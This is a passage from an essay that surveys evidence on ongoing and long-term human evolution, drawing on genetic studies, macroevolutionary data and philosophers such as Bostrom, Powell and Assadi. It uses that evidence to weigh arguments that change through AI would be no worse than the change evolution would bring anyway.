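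Colbran and colleagues also looked for stabilising selection, which keeps a trait near its average. For each of 33 traits, they measured how common the variants that raise the trait were in each population. Drift alone should make populations differ by a certain amount. If they differ by more, selection has probably pushed some of them in a particular direction, and if they differ by less, selection has probably kept them similar. The strongest result was for women's waist-hip ratio. Populations on different continents were much more alike in the variants linked to it than would be expected from drift alone. The variants linked to men's waist-hip ratio showed no such pattern, so the researchers suspect the cause is related to childbearing.

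This finding is hard to reconcile with that of Akbari and colleagues, who found that the score for waist-hip ratio fell by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in West Eurasia. But they followed one region through time and gave more weight to variants with larger effects, while Colbran and colleagues compared populations and counted only whether each variant raised or lowered the trait. Both findings could be right if the best ratio shifted somewhat when diets changed and selection kept populations close to it, though nobody has tested this yet.

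### Selection among people alive today

The first widely reported forecast of human evolution came from Framingham, a town in Massachusetts where doctors had been recording residents' health since 1948. Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2009), in *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, compared women's measurements with how many children they had. Shorter, slightly plumper women had more children, as did women with lower cholesterol and blood pressure. *Time* reported that the sample included 2,238 women, and that if nothing else changed for ten generations, the average Framingham woman in 2409 would be 2 cm shorter and 1 kg heavier. She would have her first child five months earlier and reach menopause ten months later.

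*Are humans still evolving?* (2009) explains that the team adjusted for education and smoking. The team's leader, Stephen Stearns, described the pace of evolution as medium to slow compared with other living things. His colleague Douglas Ewbank told Time that a new school lunch programme could wipe out the predicted changes, but he still expected women in 2409 to be 2 cm shorter than they would have been without selection. Jones accepted that the study was an important example of selection at work and revised his position: "Darwin's machine has not stopped, but it surely has slowed greatly".

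Newer studies are far larger. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) uses national population register data on Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had 2.14 children on average, compared with 1.74 for women with a university-level education. Among men the order was reversed, with 1.64 children for those with only primary education and 1.98 for those with a university-level education. A child inherits genes from both parents, so if the same genes affect schooling in both sexes, these two pressures would partly cancel out.

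The gap among men is probably smaller than it looks, because the register records a father only if the mother names him, and Meitern and Hõrak suspect that poorly educated fathers are the most likely to be missing. The gap became clear only among men born since 1950. Meitern and Hõrak attribute this to the return of a market economy in the 1990s, when schooling began to strongly affect men's pay and therefore their chances of finding a partner. If they are right, a change of economic system was enough to create a new selection pressure within a generation.

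Parents who had their first child earlier had more children overall. Among mothers with primary education, having a first child one standard deviation later was associated with having fewer children, by 30% of the average for women of the same age. Among university-educated mothers, the difference was 14%. Selection on birth spacing was stabilising, since parents with intermediate gaps between births had the most children.

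Despite this pressure towards early births, university-educated women born in 1977 had their first child at 27.4 on average, three years later than those born in 1966. Meitern and Hõrak think Soviet housing policy had kept the age low, because couples with a child moved up the queue for a flat. Genes cannot have caused a three-year change in eleven years. The study did not measure genes, so it shows which people had more children, but not whether their descendants will inherit whatever led them to have more.

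In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people of European descent in UK Biobank, a medical database of British volunteers. Scores that predict more schooling, higher earnings and better health were correlated with having fewer children. The pattern was much the same in the previous generation, which they studied by counting the volunteers' siblings.

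The effects are small. Some average scores changed by about 5% of a standard deviation between the oldest and youngest volunteers, who were born about 30 years apart, but emigration or differences in who volunteered could also explain this. Volunteers are healthier and better educated than the public, and correcting for that made the estimated effects of selection 48% larger on average. The correlations do not show that the genes cause people to have fewer children, so the pattern could vanish if society changed. Evolution does not require that causal link, since a variant spreads if its carriers have more children for any reason.

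Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the pattern with economics. Someone with a well-paid job can afford more children, but also gives up more pay for each hour spent looking after them. For people on low incomes, the second effect seems stronger, so genes linked to higher earnings are also linked to smaller families. Among richer people, the two effects roughly balance. The data fit this account, because selection was much weaker among people with higher incomes and more education, and for many scores it reversed among women who became mothers later. Everyone in the analysis was born before 1970, and family patterns have changed since. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui think it is probably too early to say whether selection is making a substantial difference to the average person.

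### From one generation to ten thousand years

Small effects could still matter if they lasted. Animal breeders have a simple formula for predicting how fast a trait will change, known as the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

In the equation R = h²S, S is the selection differential, the gap between the average parent and the average member of the population, counting parents once for each child they have. R is the response, or how far the next generation's average moves. h² is the heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. If a farmer breeds only from cows that give 10 litres more milk than the herd average, and the heritability is 0.3, the daughters will give about 3 litres more than the herd average. The increase is less than 10 litres because some of the mothers simply had better grass.

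If S for a human trait is 0.05 standard deviations and h² is 0.4, the population's average moves by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 standard deviations per generation. For women's height, that would be little more than a millimetre, which nobody would notice. An S of 0.05 is realistic. Meitern and Hõrak cite earlier studies that put selection against schooling at about 0.06 among women in Britain and the United States, though it was much weaker among men.

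But at 0.02 standard deviations per generation, a trait would shift by about 7 standard deviations in 10,000 years, or about 357 generations of 28 years. The average descendant would then be more extreme than any of the eight billion people alive now. Similarly, at the Framingham forecast's rate of 2 cm every 400 years, women would be half a metre shorter in 10,000 years.

Nothing like this happened in the last 10,000 years. The clearest trends in ancient DNA are about one standard deviation, and Akbari and colleagues found no steady trend in height. The real contrast is probably greater, because they measured changes in genetic scores, which vary less than the traits they predict. For a trait with a heritability of 0.4, a shift of one standard deviation in even a perfect score would mean a shift of only about 0.6 standard deviations in the trait.

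The equation is sound for one generation, but multiplying its result by 357 assumes that S and h² never change. S changes whenever diseases, diets or customs do. It also shrinks as a trait nears the value that suits people best, and may then reverse. For instance, very short women might have more dangerous births, which would stop height from falling long before it dropped by half a metre.

The environment can also make S misleading from the start. Suppose well-fed girls grow taller and later have more children. Tall women will then have larger families, and the equation will wrongly predict taller descendants. The mothers' extra height and extra children both came from being well fed, which their daughters do not inherit through their genes.

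How a population responds to natural selection depends heavily on a stable environment, as two historical populations illustrate. In a Canadian community where people kept having large families and conditions changed little, women's age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes this as a response to natural selection. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* covers a population in which selection for early births was also strong, but women's age at first birth stayed relatively high for 350 years, or up to 12 generations, perhaps because couples could not afford to marry until their mid to late twenties.

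Working backwards gives a rough idea of how much selection cancelled out. A trait with a heritability of 0.4 would move by one standard deviation in 10,000 years if S averaged only 0.007, about a seventh of the value in the example. Selection in any one century could have been many times stronger if it later weakened or changed direction.

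## What would people be like after a million years without new technology?

The stronger form of Premise 1 is that people eventually change beyond recognition. Recent evolution doesn't establish this, because its pace can't simply be extrapolated over a million years. The clearest trends in ancient DNA are about one standard deviation every 10,000 years, which would add up to 100 standard deviations in a million years. Height was not among the traits in those trends, but it illustrates the problem. A shift of that size would make the average woman about eight metres tall, or give her a height of about minus five metres if selection favoured shortness.

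But selection seldom pushes in the same direction for long. Suppose that a coin toss decides, every 10,000 years, whether women become taller or shorter by one standard deviation. Over a million years, most of the 100 steps would cancel out. The typical distance from the start after a series of random steps is the square root of their number, so average height would end up about 10 standard deviations, or 65 cm, from where it began. If the change were upward, the average woman would be 2.25 metres tall. Evidence from other animals suggests that even this estimate of the change is too high.

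### Why short-term change rarely adds up

In *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011) combined nearly 8,000 measurements of changes in body size among mammals, birds, lizards and snakes, over periods ranging from a few decades to many millions of years. Size often changed quickly over periods shorter than a million years, but the changes did not accumulate, and only over longer periods did the size differences between species keep increasing. The best-fitting model combined small fluctuations within limits with rare, large bursts of change.

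Animals could evidently change faster than this, since dog breeders have produced enormous differences in size within a few centuries. The biologist Jerry Coyne summarises a possible explanation for why they usually don't in *Want evolutionary change?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011). Being large may help animals in one valley and harm them in the next, and as long as the two populations interbreed, neither can evolve far towards the size that suits it. A lasting change needs a pressure that persists and affects the whole species, or a collapse in numbers that leaves a single small population free to respond. Coyne is not convinced by this explanation, and wants to see whether the pattern holds for traits other than body size.

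Climate alone does not seem to cause the bursts, according to a press release from Oregon State University, because many species stayed much the same while the climate changed dramatically. Farming might be a better candidate in humans. It has spread to nearly every population and lasted for thousands of years, so the recent trends in ancient DNA could conceivably be the start of a burst, though 10,000 years of data is too little to tell.

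Evolution looks slower over long periods partly because rates are calculated by dividing change by time. A dog wandering around a fenced garden may be ten metres from the door after a minute and still ten metres away after an hour. Dividing distance by time makes it seem 60 times slower over the hour, although it never slowed down. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, show that this problem affects most comparisons of evolutionary rates, and recommend looking at total change instead. Uyeda and colleagues had already done this, so the problem doesn't undermine their main result. When De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed the same body-size data, they also found a break in how change builds up over time.

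The newest test, *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* (Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade, 2026), is larger. It used family trees of 21,374 vertebrate species to reconstruct how their body sizes evolved, and found 2,408 large shifts, on about 6% of the branches. The median shift multiplied or divided weight by 1.35 per million years. After a million years at that rate, a 65 kg woman's counterpart would weigh 88 kg or 48 kg. She would be only about 16 cm taller or shorter if body proportions stayed the same, because weight depends on width and depth as well as height.

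| Assumption about height | Distance from today's average after a million years |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation every 10,000 years, always in the same direction | 6.5 m |
| Steps of the same size in random directions | typically 65 cm |
| One median shift in body size, as measured by Pagel and colleagues | about 16 cm |

Even a shift of that kind is unlikely in any given million years. TheScienceBreaker's *The sudden sprints of evolution*, a summary of an earlier study of almost 10,000 vertebrate species, reports that jumps in size happen about once every 10 million years, which would give a lineage roughly a one-in-ten chance of a jump in the next million. Pagel and colleagues found that size also wanders slowly between jumps, apparently because the best size for a species keeps changing.

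### What happened to human ancestors

The best argument for expecting large change is humanity's own past. Brain size tripled during human evolution, and about half of today's brain size has appeared in the last two million years. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, suggest that larger brains were useful because they let people store and use more of what they learned from one another.

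The human brain's doubling to today's size was a huge change by the standards of most animals, but it was slow compared with the trends in ancient DNA. The standard deviation of brain volume among living people is about a tenth of the average, so the brain grew by about five standard deviations in two million years. That is 40 times slower than the rate of one standard deviation every 10,000 years seen in ancient DNA. The growth also seems to have stopped. The palaeontologist Peter Ward reports in Scientific American's *The Future of Man* (2009) that skulls from the past several thousand generations show no continuing rapid growth, and he says the popular picture of big-brained descendants has no real scientific basis.

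*Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, is the usual example of stability. It lived from about 1.9 million years ago until roughly 110,000 years ago, about six times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Its brain grew, but its body proportions stayed fairly close to those of people today. Early toolmaking changed even less. *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) describes a period of nearly two million years in which stone tools stayed the same, perhaps because early humans' brains limited what they could learn.

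The past million years of human evolution give a rough idea of what the next million might bring. Our ancestors a million years ago walked upright and made tools, and their brains were perhaps a quarter to a third smaller than ours. A modern visitor would probably recognise them as some kind of human, but might not be able to hold a conversation with them. If the next million years bring as much change, our descendants might look odd but familiar. Changes in the mind are harder to judge because minds do not fossilise, and a change in temperament or the capacity for language could matter far more than a change in height.

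Humanity might also die out first. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, though estimates for species in general run from one to ten million. If a species has the same chance of ending in every century and lasts a million years on average, it has a 37% chance of lasting another million, however old it is. If the average is five million years, the chance is 82%. In these figures, a species ends when it dies out or when it evolves into something biologists give a new name, so they don't measure how often species are transformed. People are also far more numerous and widespread than most mammals, which protects them from many ordinary causes of extinction, but not from those they create.

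### What biologists predict

Scientific American's *Experts Tackle Question of How Humans Will Evolve* collects short forecasts from several scientists. The palaeoanthropologist Carol Ward declines to give one. She would need to know why some people leave more descendants than others, whether the reason will persist for hundreds or thousands of generations, and which genes are involved, and she thinks nobody can know these things. Tattersall thinks people are too numerous for important new variants to take hold unless a disaster fragments the population. Jones adds that even if selection has nearly stopped in rich countries, the world's genetic make-up will change as Africans become a larger share of humanity.

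In a Scientific American article, Peter Ward lists three possible futures: people stay much as they are, a new human species appears, or people merge with machines. In his main example of a new species, parents edit their children's genes for intelligence and long life. Children with edited genes then marry one another until their descendants become a separate species. That path and merging with machines both require new technology. Without it, the only future left on his list is that people stay much as they are, unless some group becomes isolated for a very long time, which is how he thinks earlier human species arose.

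Templeton takes a middle position. He expects a large, mixed population to fine-tune the adaptations it already has. He also expects mixing to erase local adaptations, such as skin colours suited to the local sunlight. But so many mutations arise among billions of people that humans could adapt quickly if conditions changed, and radically new adaptations would be more likely if the environment changed for everyone at once.

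Jaws may also keep shrinking. The danger of giving birth to a large-headed baby has limited brain size, but caesarean sections have weakened that limit. If selection still favours larger brains, Templeton expects jaws to become even smaller relative to teeth, which would cause more orthodontic problems.

These scientists disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Tattersall looks for new features that the whole species would share, while Templeton counts any change in how common genetic variants are. Jones mainly describes rich countries today. Their forecasts are compatible if the outcome depends on whether people remain one population. If people keep travelling and having children together, their descendants in a million years will probably be recognisable, but if they live in isolated groups for hundreds of thousands of years, some of those groups could become very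 different. A million years of evolution could therefore change people "beyond recognition", but this is unlikely. It is much more likely over tens of millions of years.

### How culture steers human evolution

Forecasts of human evolution also depend on how people live, and technology has always been part of that. The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old, older than any fossil assigned to the genus *Homo*. Cooking probably allowed the human gut to become shorter. Templeton explains that farming made malaria common in parts of Africa, and that selection then favoured the sickle-cell variant, which protects people who carry one copy. According to Waring and Wood, changes in diet seem to have altered the way people's teeth meet, which may have made it possible to pronounce "f" and "v".

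Fogarty and Otto (2024) note in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* that much recent human evolution is connected with farming, medicine or other cultural practices. Medicine still affects evolution. For example, women born by caesarean section are more likely to need one themselves, so the operation helps to keep that need in the population. Contraception may change selection even more, because when people can choose how many children to have, the number depends less on physical fertility and more on any inherited tendency to want a large family.

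Waring, an economist, and Wood, an ecologist, argue in a 2025 article in the journal BioScience that culture is now replacing genes as the main way people adapt. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring says that human evolution "seems to be changing gears".

Their main reason is that culture can change faster than genes. They divide the breeder's equation by the length of a generation, which gives the amount of change per year. A human generation takes about 28 years, but someone can learn a recipe in the morning and teach it in the afternoon. If every round of transmission changed a trait by the same amount, a skill that people passed on once a year would change about 28 times as fast as a genetic trait. People can also invent things on purpose and choose whom to copy, whereas mutations occur at random.

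Culture can solve a problem before genes adapt to it. Natural selection took thousands of years to spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood, but someone who lacks it today can take a pill or buy dairy-free food. Waring and Wood think such solutions have only recently come to dominate. They concede that genes still play an overwhelmingly large part in shaping human traits.

Human societies have changed faster than human genes. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, estimates that over the past 12,000 years the largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and the number of occupations rose from 2–4 to several thousand. Over roughly the same period, few genetic scores moved by even one standard deviation.

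Carmel, like Waring and Wood, also suggests that societies are becoming something like organisms, with people as their cells. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, rejects this. Natural selection can build complex organisms because they have offspring that inherit their features, but societies seldom produce daughter societies. They mostly grow, which the biologist Daniel McShea compares to a stand of aspen spreading across a hillside. Nejad Kourki also cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who points out that people learn from many others at once. Cultural traits therefore lack the clear lines of descent on which selection usually works.

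These are good reasons to doubt that societies are turning into organisms, or that selection between societies explains most of what people have learned to do. But they don't undermine the simpler claim that useful ideas can spread much faster than useful genes. If that claim is right, a forecast of humanity's future has to include its culture.

### Three possible baselines

A future "without AI" could mean at least three different things.

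In the **frozen technology** future, which premise 1 describes, people keep today's medicine, contraception and transport but invent nothing more. This future would not be entirely stable, because bacteria would keep evolving resistance to existing antibiotics and people would use up the oil. If long-distance travel survived, humanity would probably remain one population and change only moderately in a million years.

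**Ordinary cultural change without AI.** In this baseline, people keep inventing things and changing their customs, but never build AI that could transform or replace them. Natural selection would matter much less, because people could edit their genes long before it had changed them much. They might also decide to stay as they are. The line between this baseline and AI-driven change is blurred, because AI is itself a product of culture. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* asks whether people and AI could together become a new kind of evolutionary individual.

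A future with literally no technology would hardly be a human one, because people evolved to depend on tools and cooked food. The nearest workable version is a return to hunting and gathering, with simple tools and fire. Billions of people would die, and the survivors would live in small bands. Early deaths would again make natural selection strong, and genetic drift would be stronger too. Large biological changes would be most likely in this scenario, although Carmel notes that people in the Palaeolithic often moved between bands, which would slow any split into separate species.

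The inevitability version of the argument should use the second baseline, ordinary cultural change, because it depends on what would really happen without AI. Using frozen technology instead would be like letting a house burn because it would have fallen down if nobody had ever repaired it. With ordinary cultural change, the human form might disappear within centuries through gene editing, or people might preserve it for longer than it would have lasted under evolution. Mutation and natural selection would have little effect on which of these happens.

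The parity version requires only one example, even an unlikely one. The best example is a future without new technology, because people's descendants could then change gradually without anyone designing them. Past evolution would also work, since someone who does not regret that earlier humans evolved into *Homo sapiens* already accepts one large evolutionary change.

The impermanence version can use any of the three, since it requires only that the present form end at some point. But without new technology, that form would seem longer-lasting than the phrase "passing stage" suggests. If people were still recognisable in a million years, the stage would last at least 200 times as long as the time since writing was invented.

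## Would evolution left to itself lead anywhere good?

The parity version of the argument depends on premise 2, that the changes evolution would bring would not be a catastrophe. Someone who floods a village by opening a dam can't excuse it by saying that rivers flood villages too, because a natural flood is also a disaster. Similarly, we can cite evolution to excuse an equal change through AI only if the change evolution would bring is acceptable.

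"Evolution left to itself" is hard to define, though. *Humane evolution* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2008) points out that people have already weakened selection on themselves through better food, hygiene and safer societies. Even leaving a species alone because people like wild things is a form of human control, just as a ranger who lets a forest grow wild to please visitors is still managing it. The phrase makes most sense if it means that nobody deliberately chooses which traits will spread.

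### Does evolution bring progress?

Nick Bostrom calls the belief that evolution tends to make things better the Panglossian view, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that everything is for the best. Its supporters can point out that evolution turned unconscious cells into thinking people, who have since made their own lives much longer and richer. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which shares its title with Templeton's article, Bostrom argues that this record is weak evidence about the future.

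Evolution's success on Earth so far may be a matter of luck. Suppose that on 999 of every 1,000 planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone there can think about evolution. Everyone who does think about it will live on one of the rare planets where life survived, and will look back on billions of years of success. They would see the same thing if success were certain everywhere, so they can't tell from their planet's history whether success is rare or certain. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

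The lottery reply applies only to events that had to happen for anyone to be here to ask the question. It doesn't apply to the last few centuries, since people were already asking such questions before they had vaccines or railways. For recent progress, Bostrom relies on the simpler point that a good trend can end even if it didn't arise by chance.

A rise in complexity doesn't show that selection favours it, either. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the history of life to a drunkard staggering about beside a wall, who has no preferred direction but can't go through the wall, and so tends to end up further from it. Life began about as simple as it could be, so even random changes would eventually have produced some complicated organisms, though most living things are still single cells.

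The assumption of progress also appears in recent philosophy. In a footnote to *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what human extinction would mean, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers the possibility that *Homo sapiens* will evolve into another human species. "Due to the way evolution works", she writes, the new species "would likely have even higher capacities".

Evolutionary theory doesn't support the idea that evolution left to itself would lead somewhere good. An ability tends to shrink over generations if individuals with more of it leave fewer descendants. Whales lost their hind legs, and many cave fish lost their eyes. Large brains have a disadvantage too, since a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain about a third the size of ours. Some researchers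 think it evolved from larger-brained ancestors, though others disagree.

Without new technology, a new human species would most likely arise through long isolation in small groups, conditions in which Templeton expects harmful variants to become common. Finneron-Burns mentions a case, borrowed from Bostrom, in which people evolve to be numerous but unintelligent. Her footnote's main point still holds because it is about attitudes. Few people who worry about extinction would mourn *Homo sapiens* if a more capable species descended from it, but their attitude gives no reason to expect such a species.

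### What natural selection can't do, and what it costs

In *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2011), the philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan compare ordinary evolution, which they call unintentional genetic modification, with the intentional kind that gene editing makes possible. They conclude that intentional modification could do more for human well-being and may also be morally better. They reject the idea that natural selection resembles a master engineer whose work people would be foolish to touch. In a 1977 lecture quoted in *Tinkering with genes and embryos*, the biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes something that works from whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer, who follows a plan and uses materials made for the job.

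*The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* (Locke, 2020) counts a dozen shortcomings of evolution on Powell and Buchanan's list, including poor design and selection for survival over the best result. Some of these limits follow from how selection works. It can spread only the variants that mutation supplies. Each step also has to be good enough for its carriers to leave descendants, so a large population can rarely go through a less fit stage to reach a fitter one.

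Selection also does little about harm that comes late in life. Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, usually appears after people have had their children, so selection removes the variant behind it only slowly. Evolved desires can also outlast the conditions that made them useful. *Better Than Human*, a review of Buchanan's book in the Washington Independent Review of Books, gives the example of cravings for rich food, which helped people when food was scarce and now make them ill.

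Powell and Buchanan's moral objection is that ordinary evolution destroys life wantonly and often causes suffering on a massive scale. Selection through survival works only because some people die before they can have children.

Suffering can continue even after a population has adapted. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects a child against malaria, but two copies cause a severe blood disease. If the variant makes up 10% of copies of the gene in a region, about 18% of children inherit one copy and 1% inherit two. Selection can hold the variant near that level for as long as malaria lasts, because people with one copy do better than people with none. Some children in every generation would then be born with the blood disease, whereas mosquito nets protect children against malaria without causing another illness.

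In *A future without genetic engineering*, Powell argues that the better conventional medicine becomes, the more people will rely on it to develop normal abilities, unless somebody also corrects their genes. This is the same outcome as Lynch's planetary hospital, reached in a different way, and Powell considers it a moral reason to use genetic engineering.

Powell and Buchanan do find some truth in appeals to the wisdom of nature, and conclude that genetic engineers need rules of caution. In the journal version of *Breaking evolution's chains*, they base these rules on how traits develop in a living body, because what a trait originally evolved to do can be misleading. Similarly, an electrician removing a wire from an old house needs to know which lights would go out, regardless of why the wire was first installed.

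A writer in The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of human enhancement, thinks Buchanan makes evolution sound too haphazard. Many genes have stayed much the same for very long periods, and new traits often come from small changes in how old genes interact. The writer compares the body to a society whose customs contain knowledge that nobody planned, and points to the terrible record of attempts to redesign societies. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that evolution serves human interests. People can abandon customs that make them miserable, but a gene will spread if its carriers have more children, even if it makes them miserable.

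### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom worries less about poor design than about competition. In both of his scenarios, brain emulation has become possible, and the emulated people, whom he calls uploads, can copy themselves.

In the first scenario, uploads start to outsource mental work, as firms outsource cleaning. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and finally an executive module to run its life. Uploads that enjoy doing their own thinking are less efficient, so they gradually lose ground. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only modules that trade with one another. If none of the resulting systems is conscious, the society will be rich and technically brilliant, but in a sense uninhabited. Bostrom doesn't mind if machines take the place of biological people, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

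The uploads in the second scenario stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. People like jokes, games, music and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors leave descendants. In a different economy, the most successful beings might be those that never stop working and want nothing else.

Art and play may have evolved partly as displays, like a peacock's tail, that advertise qualities that are hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that this function would preserve them. Uploads would not need to attract mates, and auditors could inspect their abilities directly, much as banks now check a borrower's accounts instead of judging wealth by an expensive watch. Some displays of this kind also have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for instance, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

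Bostrom presents these outcomes as possibilities rather than predictions, to show that confidence in evolution is unjustified. The first depends on consciousness being useless for the work that needs doing, or requiring too many resources. If conscious minds do some of that work better, competition will preserve them, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

### Which parts apply to ordinary biology?

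The outsourcing scenario hardly applies to people with biological brains, because they can't remove the part that does arithmetic and rent a better one. Abilities that people stop needing may dwindle, but only over a very long time. Uploads could also multiply far faster than people. Bostrom thinks their numbers could double within days, whereas a biological population would take about 48 years if every couple raised three children.

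Bostrom's claim that human preferences are out of equilibrium with present conditions does apply. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Few do, because people evolved to want sex and to care for their children, which was enough before contraception. Bostrom expects that if technology stopped advancing, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control, unless a culture that favours large families spread first. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman in a 1953 study.

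A small difference in family size could be enough to turn a minority into a majority. Suppose that 1% of people come from families that raise three children per couple and always pass on the habit, while everyone else raises two. The minority grows by half in each generation and becomes the majority after 12 generations, or about 340 years. Real families pass on habits much less reliably, and many children leave strict communities, so the change would be slower and might never happen.

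If it did happen, the main harm would be poverty. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. If technology were frozen, economic growth would eventually stop, but a population with a strong desire for children would keep growing until it could barely feed itself. Voluntary limits on family size might not last, because people who ignored them would leave more descendants. This is the most serious threat to premise 2 from ordinary biology, and it could happen without any visible change in the human body.

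Otherwise, biological change is slow enough to make premise 2 fairly plausible over a million years. People would probably still be recognisable, and there is no particular reason to think they would lose consciousness or the ability to enjoy things. But premise 2 is then plausible mainly because the change would be modest, so the parity version would excuse only equally modest change through AI, which is much less than AI successionists want.

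### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition can also reshape societies without changing anyone's genes. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical example. Farmers could get more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Most people would probably have voted against the change, but a worldwide vote was impossible in the Stone Age.

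An evolutionary future is not bad by definition, and Assadi leaves open how good or bad one would be. But fitness and goodness are different properties, and it would be strange if they always went together. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germ would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good.

Modern life can make competition seem weaker than it is. Countries keep many practices that appear to put them at a disadvantage, such as strict limits on nuclear power. Assadi suggests that they can do so partly because technology changes too quickly for the most competitive practices of one period to spread everywhere before the next begins. People are also far richer than they need to be to survive. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices would have time to spread. Under the frozen technology baseline, people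 may therefore have less and less choice about how to live.

According to Assadi, any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but harm everyone in the long run.
- States or other groups could coordinate without one. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, for instance, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day.
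- Defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their rivals, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands once could.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are absent, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who puts these three probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% should think an evolutionary future at least 21% likely, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out first. To get the bound below 1% with three equal probabilities, they would have to think each condition nearly 80% likely to hold if the earlier ones failed. Assadi doesn't endorse particular figures, and the bound is lower if competition might be harmless without any of these safeguards.

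### The dangers of taking control

Bostrom concludes that if evolution is heading somewhere terrible, only a "singleton" could prevent that outcome. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a permanent alliance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly holds that if values are drifting in a bad direction, they need more steering.

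Bostrom reaches his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Preventing harmful types of mind from arising would probably require a society that banned all experimentation. A better policy would change incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising beings that keep their full range of experience. But a single country acting alone would lose out to less scrupulous rivals, so the policy would have to cover everyone.

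The obvious objection is that a world government could become a tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears that a worldwide totalitarian state could last much longer than earlier ones, because its rulers would see no better-run country next door and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Even a well-meaning world government might decay without competitors. It might also not last. Assadi notes that a million years of world government would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make a permanent oppressive regime more likely, so he doesn't conclude that people should start building a singleton now.

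A central authority could also make an honest mistake and then make it permanent. Twentieth-century eugenicists were sure they knew which traits to encourage, and governments forcibly sterilised people based on their mistaken ideas about heredity. A world authority with the same confidence would have no foreign critics. Advanced AI could make its errors last even longer, because whatever kept good goals stable would also preserve bad ones. Assadi points out that AI systems in charge of a civilisation would not have to age or die, and that people could reset them if their goals began to drift.

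Genetic uniformity is another danger. Powell (2010), in *The Evolutionary Biological Implications of Human Genetic Engineering*, describes how potato blight ruined Ireland's crop because farmers had planted clones of one variety over wide areas. He argues that genetic engineering would hardly reduce human diversity and would be more likely to help the species last. His argument is more plausible if millions of parents choose separately than if one authority makes the same choice for everybody.

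Bostrom replies that a singleton could allow experiments and step in only when one turned dangerous. He also suggests that uploads could give a trusted overseer the power to undo changes to their own minds before they make them. Both ideas depend on an overseer whose judgement stays sound and whom others can remove if it doesn't.

The case for a single authority is strongest for uploads, because a population that doubles in days could outrun any slower response. Biological evolution leaves far more time. Even if harmful mutations built up as fast as Lynch fears, countries would have centuries to try different policies, compare the results and abandon the ones that failed.

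## If humanity would change anyway, is change through AI less bad?

According to the inevitability version of the argument, AI would take little from humanity if humanity were going to lose its present form anyway. But everyone dies eventually, and nobody accepts this as an excuse for killing. Someone who poisons a woman of 40 takes 45 years from her if she would otherwise have lived to 85. Her mortality limits the loss to 45 years, but that is still a large loss. The poisoner would have no right to kill her even if she had only a day left.

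The excuse that it would happen anyway is even weaker for a species than for an individual. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk, points out that humanity survives because people die at different times. Each generation raises the next before dying, so the species can outlast each of its members. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes avoiding extinction during a given period from avoiding it for ever. Avoiding it for ever may be impossible, but delaying it is still worthwhile, just as it is worth treating a child's pneumonia even though the child will eventually die.

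### Three ways to count the loss

The loss from AI is the difference between two futures:

loss = value of the baseline course − value of the AI course

Suppose the present human form would last another million years without AI, but AI ends it in 2100. A million years is a reasonable guess if technology stood still. The size of the loss depends on what someone values.

If AI cut the human form's remaining time from a million years to 74, someone who values that form for its own sake would see more than 99.99% of its future lost. That figure may overstate the loss, because evolution would alter the form gradually and people might value the later stages less. If its value fell steadily to nothing over the million years, the loss would be equivalent to about 500,000 years of the present form. Eventual change therefore makes the loss finite rather than endless, but 500,000 years is still longer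 than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

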